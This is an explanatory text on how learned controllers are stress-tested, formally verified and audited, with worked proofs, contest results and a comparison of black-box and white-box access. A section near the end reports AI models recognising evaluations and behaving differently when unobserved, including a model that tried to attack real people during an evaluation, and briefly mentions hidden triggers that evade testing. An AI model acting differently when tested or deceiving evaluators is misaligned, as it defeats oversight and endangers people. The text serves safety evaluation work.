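Testers can sample dangerous conditions more often only after someone has found them. Deliberately searching for conditions that make a controller fail is called falsification. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applies one such method, adaptive stress testing, to a prototype system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. A search program chose the random events at each step of a simulated encounter, looking for the most likely sequence that ended in a near collision. The program needed to control the simulator's randomness but did not need to see inside the system, so the method suits a buyer with black-box access.

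The score for a run is roughly the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its events, plus a large bonus for a failure. If a crash can result from either one gust with a probability of one in 10,000 or three milder gusts with a probability of one in ten each, the milder gusts score higher, because their combined probability is one in 1,000. If the score left out probability, the search might return only freak accidents that engineers could reasonably ignore.

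The search finds failures but does not measure how often they happen. If 40 of 100 searched runs end in a crash, the controller's failure rate is not 40 per cent, because the program was trying to cause crashes. The probability of the most likely crash can also be far lower than the failure rate, because it leaves out all the other ways to crash. If a controller has one route to a crash with a probability of one in a million and 1,000 other routes with half that probability each, its failure rate is about one in 2,000, some 500 times the probability of the most likely route. If the search finds no crash, the search may just have been poor, as with CORE-RL's "adversarial" disturbances.

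Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance sampling. They started from a model of how people drive and trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres. Most moments in traffic don't affect safety, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones. They also gave each run a weight. If a human driver would cut in at a given moment one time in 1,000, and the trained car does so one time in ten, each cut-in divides the run's weight by 100.

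Limiting the changes to critical moments also keeps the weights usable. If the trained cars changed the odds at every step, the ratios would multiply. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives less than 0.00003. A few runs would then determine the whole estimate. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

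That speed addresses the problem Kalra and Paddock raised for crashes that arise from other drivers' behaviour, provided the traffic model is accurate. The weights correct for making a known manoeuvre more common, but they cannot add one that the model lacks. A network may also learn one reliable way of causing crashes and miss others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a generative model to produce varied runs that end in failure. The model covered more kinds of failure than earlier black-box methods did.

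Even a varied search can only test situations that the simulator contains. Aggressive simulated traffic on an open freeway, however well trained, would never have revealed that a car drives into construction closures. Someone first had to add a closure to the simulation and count entering it as a failure.

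## What can mathematical proof add to testing?

A test runs a controller under some of the conditions it may meet, while a proof covers every condition in a set. Suppose a controller turns the wrong way only when one of its sensor readings is between 0.70000 and 0.70001. If the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, 10,000 random tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. An attempt to prove that the controller turns the right way for every reading between 0 and 1 would fail, because the statement is false.

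Researchers call this kind of proof formal verification. Most of the tools in the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues check one decision at a time and ignore what happens afterwards.

### Checking a single decision

A typical requirement is that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must not choose to drive forward. The proof has to cover every combination of sensor readings possible in that situation. These combinations form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each reading. A program then calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Marchesini and colleagues used this approach to compare training seeds for their simulated boat.

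A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let x be how far a robot has drifted from the middle of its lane, and y the steering correction:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot tips over if y exceeds 1.2, so the task is to prove that y is at most 1.2 for every x from −2 to 2.

1. The simplest method tracks only ranges. Here h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. That is too loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is then 1.
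2. A better method bounds each neuron with a straight line in x, which keeps track of how the neurons move together. In this range, h₁ is never above x/2 + 1, and h₂ is never below x/2 − 1/2. Subtracting one from the other gives y ≤ 1.5, which is still not enough.
3. The last step is to split the range at x = 0. From −2 to 0, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. From 0 to 2, h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y is at most 1. Both halves are below 1.2, which completes the proof.

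Tracking ranges alone would also work eventually, but it would take five pieces instead of two.

The lines in step 2 come from a general rule. If a neuron's input z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any α from 0 to 1. A program can search for the α that gives the tightest final bound. One leading verification program, α,β-CROWN, is named partly after this search. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it on controllers. The program first looks for a counterexample, by repeatedly adjusting the inputs to bring the network closer to a violation. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole box. It then splits the box wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It ends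 with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

An attempt at a proof can run out of time because the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Most computer scientists believe none exists. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the network is a linear function. But 128 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

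A cleverer method can't avoid this in general, because a network can encode any logic puzzle. If a and b are 0 for false and 1 for true, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is true, and ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are. A few more neurons can penalise inputs between 0 and 1. Determining whether any input makes such a network output 1 then amounts to determining whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard.

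In practice, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small box, so many cases are manageable. Approximation also saves time. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead an aircraft collision-avoidance network to an unsafe decision. An approximate method, PREMAP, found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, without wrongly including any safe inputs. Its map is useful for finding faults, but it cannot show that the inputs outside it are safe, because it omits about a tenth of the unsafe region.

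### Following the closed loop

A proof about single decisions doesn't show that a whole run is safe, because errors compound in a closed loop. To prove that a whole run is safe, a program needs equations for how the machine moves. From all possible starting states, it calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in after one step, and repeats this for each later step. If no reachable set contains a failure state, including the sets for times between the controller's updates, the machine is safe for the period covered.

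The calculated sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a controller corrects half of a robot's drift from the middle of its lane at every step. A robot that starts within a metre of the middle is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. A program that tracks only ranges would calculate that the drift is between −1 and 1 metres and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, so the drift after one step could be as large as 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the calculated limit on the drift would be 58 metres. Serious tools therefore track how the controller's command depends on the state, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

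Sasaki and colleagues report how such tools performed in the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest. The table gives some of the results for the three tools that model the controllers as updating at fixed intervals.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Motion covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
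| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Four-rotor drone reaching a height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | no proof | no result | no proof |

The size of the network doesn't reliably predict how hard a controller is to verify. CORA proved the 12-variable drone safe in half a minute but took much longer on a robot with four variables. Training also affects verification time. The robust version of that robot's controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard version.

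The spacecraft controller looks stable in simulation, but CORA's reachable sets grow too large to be useful, so the result is "unknown" rather than "unsafe". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. JuliaReach could prove a weaker statement, with the range of starting speeds cut in half. For the drone, it needed a starting region 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume. A controller described as "verified" may therefore have been verified only for a small set of starting states, so readers need to check which set was used.

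No network in the contest has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. Marzari and colleagues consider proofs about controllers with memory, and about transformers, an open problem. They also say the field lacks standard benchmarks for proofs about whole runs of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. ARCH-COMP only partly fills that gap, since many of its controllers were trained to copy a conventional controller.

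Calculating backwards as well as forwards can save time. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate which states could lead to a failure within the last few steps. They then only have to show that the forward sets avoid failure until those steps begin, and contain none of those states when they do. To prove that a machine reaches its goal, they instead calculate a set of states from which it is certain to get there, and show that the forward set ends up inside that set.

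For a simple car with four state variables and a network of 1,000 neurons, the forward method took 2,928 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and avoids danger. FABRIC took 385 seconds for one proof and 409 for the other, nearly four times as fast overall. For an aircraft model with six state variables, FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward method, which needed two hours to cover one second of flight. Making the aircraft's network four times as wide added only 3 per cent to the forward method's time, so most of the difficulty came from the aircraft's equations and the number of variables.

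The number of variables matters because each one that is split multiplies the number of pieces. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces. The toy robot in the Goal task has 32 readings just for hazards and the goal, and cutting each reading's range in half once would give more than four billion pieces.

### Proofs with no time limit

A proof that covers five seconds is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. Reachable sets can sometimes give a guarantee with no time limit. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that if the set for one step lies inside the set for the step before, the machine will stay inside that earlier set from then on. If no set up to that point contains a failure state, the machine will never reach one.

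Another approach is to find a barrier function, which some safety filters also use. It assigns a number h(x) to every state x and must meet three conditions:

- h(x) is at least 0 in every starting state.
- h(x) is negative in every failure state.
- Wherever h(x) is at least 0, its rate of change is at least −αh(x), for some fixed positive α.

The third condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe region, but lowers its maximum approach speed as it gets closer. Suppose a robot can set its speed directly and must stay at least 0.1 metres from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 0.1 metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. At 2.1 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.1 metres, its maximum approach speed is zero, so it never gets closer.

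A barrier function shows that a machine stays out of danger, but not that it gets anywhere. A Lyapunov function V, which Calafiore and El Ghaoui's check also uses, shows that it settles at a target. If g(x) is the state that follows x, then V must be 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. For the robot that corrects half its drift at each step, V(x) = x² works, because V falls by three-quarters every time.

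The inequality has to hold throughout a region that the machine cannot leave. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition that α,β-CROWN can check on a box of states. For every state in the box, either V is at least a fixed level ρ, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in the box. A machine that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there forever, because each step keeps it in the box and V can only fall.

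Finding a suitable function is often harder than checking one. For complicated machines, researchers train a second neural network to act as V or h, and then have to verify it together with the controller. Using the verifier's own bounds during training can make verification easier. A controller for a simplified drone trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

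*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, instead reuses proofs that control engineers already have. The method starts from a rule that lists the safe actions in each state and has already been proved correct for the machine's physics. A cruise control, for instance, may always brake fully, but may accelerate only if the gap to the car ahead is large enough. The method then checks that the network always picks a permitted action. Although this check covers single decisions, combining it with the rule's proof guarantees safety for a trip of any length. Unlike a safety filter, which enforces similar rules while the machine is running, this proof shows beforehand that the network will never break them. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped the unsafe states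 in others.

### What a proof depends on

All these methods need the network's weights, equations for its surroundings and a formal definition of harm. A buyer with black-box access lacks the weights and often the equations. A test also needs a defined failure event, but someone watching it may notice harm that nobody defined. A proof covers only what its definitions and equations describe. In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, the car ahead drives at a constant speed, so the proof does not apply if the car ahead brakes.

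Small details of the equations can change the result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum problem, the controller updates its command every twentieth of a second, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, which can model only continuous control, found that the same network fails. The equations may also be unrealistically exact. Those for the contest's simple car allow for an unknown error in acceleration of at most 0.0001 units. Li and colleagues show how to include larger disturbances, as long as the disturbances have a known limit.

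A proof can also misrepresent the network's arithmetic. Most tools treat weights as exact real numbers, but the deployed network often uses rounded ones. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) showed that ignoring this rounding can lead to wrong conclusions about a network's safety.

Suppose the two-neuron network's output is h₁ − 0.85h₂ instead of h₁ − h₂. The largest correction is then 1.15, so a proof that it stays within 1.2 is correct. If the onboard computer stores weights in steps of 0.25, it rounds 0.85 to 0.75. The largest correction becomes 1.25, and the robot tips over. If it stores them in steps of 0.5, it rounds 0.85 to 1, and the robot is safe again. So more precision is not always safer, as Lechner also found, and a proof for one precision doesn't carry over to another.

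Lechner proposes verifying the rounded network bit by bit. The experiments on rounding mostly used image classifiers, so they do not show how often rounding makes a robot unsafe. But a test of the finished controller on its own hardware includes the rounding without anyone having to model it, as they would for a proof.

### Weighing tests against proofs

Marzari and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot rule out failures, and Li and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing cannot give. Even a very long test without a failure leaves the upper bound on the failure rate above zero, and that bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. A proof also covers inputs that an attacker might choose, which random tests may never include.

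One objection is that a proof about a simplified model gives little assurance about a real machine, and the researchers who build these tools largely accept it. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality among the field's open problems, because most methods assume that the system's equations are known or nearly known. Akinwande and colleagues observe that industry relies on sampling because it works on large systems.

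But the sceptic's objection applies equally to simulated tests, because a simulator is also a model. If the simulator and the proof use the same equations, the proof is stronger evidence about the states it covers. Testing is better when it uses the real machine, or when the system is too complicated for a proof. Most robots that steer by camera are too complicated, so for now most of the evidence about them has to come from tests.

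A failed proof is weak evidence of danger. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller without a proof may still be safe, because the calculated sets are too large. They also note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether such a system can reach a given state.

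### Using both

Verification tools already combine testing and proof. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, because a single violation makes the proof pointless. If a run shows a violation, CORA recalculates the run with guaranteed bounds to confirm that the violation isn't a numerical error.

A proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose it rules out failure from the starting states of 90 per cent of episodes, and a tester runs 45 episodes from the remaining 10 per cent without a failure. At 90 per cent confidence, the failure rate in that remainder is below 5 per cent, so the overall rate is below 0.5 per cent. Showing this by testing alone would take 460 episodes without a failure. This calculation depends on the proof using the right equations and on the tester knowing how often each kind of starting state occurs.

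Engineers can check a proof's equations against the real machine by measuring quantities such as braking and delay. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the proof's assumptions fail in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes, they still need 230 episodes without a breach, the same number as for counting failures directly. But they can reuse the measurements for every controller that runs on that machine.

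A failed proof can help testers by mapping the inputs that lead to unsafe decisions, which shows them which conditions to run more often. Kresse and colleagues also use failed proofs to repair controllers. Their program finds the step at which the set of reachable states includes an unsafe one, then works backwards to find an earlier decision that could have prevented it. The method works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each, so it can change the action in a few cells without altering the rest. It repaired controllers for a cruise control, a docking spacecraft and a small car until they passed the check. Each repaired controller still needs its own tests on the real machine, because the repair relies on the same equations as the proof.

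## What can no black-box test establish?

A buyer without the weights cannot attempt such proofs and can only examine the controller's outputs. No number of these outputs can show that the controller never fails. Suppose the buyer sends the controller a million different observations and every command it returns is safe. Another controller could return the same commands for those observations but drive at full speed for all others. The test records would be identical, so the buyer could not use them to tell which controller they had.

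Edward Moore proved in 1956 that, for any machine with a finite number of internal states and any finite set of experiments, there are other machines that would give the same results in those experiments but a different result in some further one (recounted in Fields 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

A tester can try every possible input only if there are few enough of them. Two sensor readings with 256 levels each have 65,536 combinations, but the toy robot's 32 readings for hazards and the goal would have about 10⁷⁷ at the same precision. Even trying every input is not enough if the controller has a memory, because its command may then depend on what came before. For example, a controller that counts its steps could behave perfectly for a million steps and then behave differently.

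These limits don't invalidate an upper bound on the failure rate, because the bound means only that failures are rare in the tested conditions.

Conditions that are rare in testing may also be common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose it snows in one test drive out of 10,000 but in half of the owner's drives. One car handles snow perfectly, and another fails every time it snows. A tester who runs 1,000 random drives has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no snow. Both cars then produce the same results, so the tester has to give them the same estimate, although their true failure rates for this owner are 0 and 50 per cent. Any estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

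Srivastava proves a general limit. If the dangerous condition has probability ε in testing and δ in use, and it raises the failure rate by L, then after m random tests the average error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the example this is 11 percentage points. A tester who knows that the owner lives somewhere snowy can test in snow, so the limit matters most for conditions that nobody thought to include. Triggers that someone deliberately hides in a model can also escape testing.

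### A limit on how fast the output can change

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that a finite number of queries can support a guarantee if the tester adds an assumption. One that helps is a known limit on how much the output can change when the input changes a little. For a controller f, the limit is a number K such that

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K |x₁ − x₂| for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

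Mathematicians call the smallest such K the Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a controller reads the distance to an obstacle, between 0 and 1 metre, and outputs a speed that must never exceed 0.5 metres per second. A tester tries 11 distances, 0.1 metres apart, and gets a speed of 0.3 each time. Between two neighbouring distances a and b, the speed can rise from f(a) by at most K per metre, and it has to come back down to f(b) no faster than that. The highest speed it can reach in between is therefore

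[f(a) + f(b)]/2 + K(b − a)/2.

If K is 2, the highest possible speed is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so eleven queries prove that the controller is safe at every distance in the range. If K is 10, the formula gives 0.8, which doesn't prove that the controller is safe. The tester would need points 0.04 metres apart, or 26 queries, and if K is 1,000, 2,501 queries. If no K is known, the speed between two tested points could be anything, however close the points are.

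*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) uses the mirror image of this formula to find the lowest possible output. Its program makes each new query where the output could be lowest, so it makes few queries in ranges that are already clearly safe. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it does need a value for K.

Queries can show that a value of K is too low but not that it is high enough, as with limits on a simulator's error. A reliable value of K has to come from the weights, from physics or from the vendor.

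The method also requires far more computation as the number of readings grows. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) applies a similar rule to a grid of points in several dimensions. A grid with 26 values for each of the toy robot's 32 readings would have about 2 × 10⁴⁵ points.

### Why neural networks seldom come with a useful limit

Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, even with the weights. Engineers can instead calculate a limit on how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiply these limits. The result is a valid limit for the whole network but usually far too high, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change as much as they can. If three layers can each amplify a change tenfold, the calculated limit is 1,000, even if the whole network never amplifies a change more than fivefold.

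Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep this product small while training networks to predict text. Their largest network reached 21 per cent accuracy with a limit below 10, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary network. To match the ordinary network's accuracy, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. This calculated limit described the resulting network poorly, as its largest internal value on a sample of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary network.

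Results were better for a simpler network that classifies images, which had a limit of 15.2, compared with about 7,600 for a conventionally trained network with the same accuracy. Many controllers are small networks too, so a vendor who trains for a low limit may be able to offer a useful one. But a low limit is not always desirable. A robot with an obstacle straight ahead has to go left or right, and a tiny shift in the obstacle's position may be a good reason to reverse its command.

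For a whole run, the limit has to cover the closed loop, and it can grow exponentially with time. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, each control step of length h multiplies the permitted difference between two runs by

(1 + AKh) e^(Bh),

where K is the controller's limit, and A and B limit how strongly the machine's motion responds to commands and to its own state. If all three are 1 and h is a tenth of a second, the factor is about 1.2 per step, or 300 million after ten seconds. Two robots that start a millimetre apart could then end up 300 kilometres apart as far as the limit is concerned, even if both actually drive to the same spot.

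A tester can avoid this explosion by assuming a lower limit for the whole loop. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) sets it to 1 for one neural controller, on the grounds that the controller stabilises its machine. But a stable system can enlarge small differences before it shrinks them, so stability alone does not justify that value. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) reports that such limits are often hard to estimate or very loose.

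### The worst case and the cause of a failure

The greatest harm a tester has observed shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Finding something worse requires a search, which is much slower without the weights. Without them, a tester has to change one reading at a time to learn how small changes affect the command, which takes 32 extra queries per step for the toy robot's hazard and goal readings. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box attacks, which use the weights.

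Another approach is to attack a model whose weights are available, then test the target on the inputs that made that model fail. A buyer could train a copy of the controller on its recorded commands and attack the copy. This may reveal real failures, but finding none would not rule them out, since the copy may behave differently on the inputs where the original fails.

The cause of a failure is also hard to determine from outside the system. Suppose a robot drives into a glass bottle. Its sensor software may have discarded the faint reflection, the network may never have been trained on glass, or a safety filter may have replaced a good command with a bad one. The tester can paint the bottle and run the test again. If the robot now avoids it, the bottle's transparency contributed to the failure, but the tester still doesn't know which component is at fault. Retraining the network on glass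 bottles won't help if the sensor software is discarding the reflection.

Casper and colleagues warn that people who explain a model's behavior by changing its inputs often mistake correlation for cause. Accident investigators may have no better option. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or incident-response team, whose conclusions deserve less confidence than those of an investigator who has the model and its training records.

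### Is it still the same model?

A test result applies to one model, but a buyer who uses a remote service sees only the service's answers. Fields points out that Moore's theorem also applies here: no finite set of observations can prove that the same system produced all of them. Resending stored observations, as described earlier, catches many changes but not all. If a vendor tries out a new version on a random 1 per cent of requests, there is a 13 per cent chance that 200 stored observations will all go to the old version.

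With version pinning, the vendor gives each release a fixed name and agrees to keep it available and unchanged, and the buyer's software requests that release by name. This keeps ordinary updates from accidentally changing the model the buyer uses, but the buyer still has to trust the vendor to run the named release.

Signed weights give stronger evidence when the file is on the buyer's own machine:

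1. The vendor calculates a checksum of the file and signs it with a secret key.
2. The tester checks the signature and records the checksum in the certificate.
3. Before loading the file, the buyer's machine recalculates the checksum and compares it with the one in the certificate.

This works with a sealed file, so the vendor does not have to reveal the weights. The signed package should also include the input scaling and any safety filter.

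A signed file is not enough for a remote service, because the buyer cannot see whether the server is running it. Some servers have a security chip that records which software has loaded and signs the record. The buyer then relies on the chip and its manufacturer as well as the vendor. In either case, a valid signature identifies the model but is no evidence that it is safe.

### Does it behave the same when nobody is testing it?

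The statistics in GS and colleagues' certificates assume that all episodes are independent draws from the same distribution. Using the result to predict failures in service also assumes that the controller behaves the same whether or not it is observed. If a controller fails in 1 per cent of episodes during tests and 20 per cent at other times, a test of 10,000 episodes will measure the 1 per cent rate precisely but will not detect the 20 per cent rate.

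This assumption is already in doubt for language models. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can recognise tests and deceive may appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently in use. Monitoring the model in use might catch the difference, but tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

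A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The AI company Anthropic looked for an effect of this recognition on its language model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and in 43 per cent of transcripts the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the published results do not show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Behaviour could change for the worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during an evaluation while reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated.

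Physical controllers have also behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an emissions test from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position. The cars limited their emissions during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so the case is not evidence that a learned controller would pick up the same behaviour in training. The results for language models are not direct evidence about robots either. A small network that receives only distances and speeds has much less information to recognise a test with than a model that reads instructions. Large robot models that take camera images and written instructions are a more plausible concern. CORE-RL could not have detected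 the problem in any controller, because all of its episodes were tests.

A buyer can check whether a controller behaves differently during formal tests by mixing test situations into ordinary work, without telling the vendor which situations are tests, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates differ, either the conditions have changed or the controller responds to being tested, and outputs alone may not show which. Access to the model's internals can help. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it acts on it.

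### How much access does a tester need?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, and that every audit should state what access the auditors had. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unjustified trust. Most of their evidence comes from language and image models, but they cite work in which attackers with access to the weights produced stronger attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

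A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because such access works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and provides evidence about the system itself instead of a description of it. The paper also calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong because it holds only if the system in use is the same model and behaves as it did in the test. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two titles suggest.

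Srivastava's comparison of white-box and black-box testing also needs care, because only the white-box tester may draw samples from real use. To estimate a failure rate to within five percentage points at 90 per cent confidence, the white-box tester needs about 34,000 samples under Srivastava's formula, even with a perfect method of reading the model's internals. A black-box tester who could run the controller on samples from real use would need only about 600, by Hoeffding's inequality. Access to realistic conditions can therefore matter more than access to the weights when measuring how often a controller fails.

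Vendors have reasons to keep the weights secret. Anyone with a copy can use the controller without paying, and a competitor may learn from the design. A leak could also help an attacker search for failures. Casper and colleagues also suggest less admirable motives, since an audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more restrictive, although some still publish their weights.

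In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat plausible for source code, because a learned controller's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. But testers could use the weights in addition to running the controller, so the claim does not justify withholding them.

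Testers can have several forms of access between having only a sealed controller and having a full copy. The names for these forms come from Casper and colleagues, and the last column shows what each form means for a controller.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send observations and record commands | The failure rate is below a certain level in the tested conditions |
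| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each action | Some safe commands were close to being unsafe ones |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the vendor's server, without copying the weights | No reading in a given range leads to a forbidden command, if a proof succeeds |
| White-box | Study the weights directly | The same, without relying on the vendor's server to run the analysis correctly |
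| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, records and internal test results | A failure probably came from a gap in the training data, or the vendor tried twenty controllers and submitted the best |

Outside-the-box access does not depend on the other forms of access, so a vendor could provide training records without revealing the weights. It is also the only form that would normally show how many controllers the vendor rejected, which affects how much evidence a passing result provides.

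Casper and colleagues propose ways for a vendor to give auditors stronger access while keeping control of the weights. Auditors could develop their analysis on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the vendor's premises, under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Designing a remote service that is flexible and secure remains an open problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the model's internal values.

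Limits on the number of queries can prevent a black-box test from producing statistically significant results, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out. A test of 10,000 episodes with 1,000 steps each requires ten million queries, which takes 28 hours at 100 queries per second but nearly four months at one per second.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outside evaluators may need grey-box or white-box access for high-stakes questions, but that AI developers still decide how much access to give. A buyer of a controller has more leverage than an outside researcher and can make the purchase conditional on query limits, version pinning and access to the weights in a secure room.
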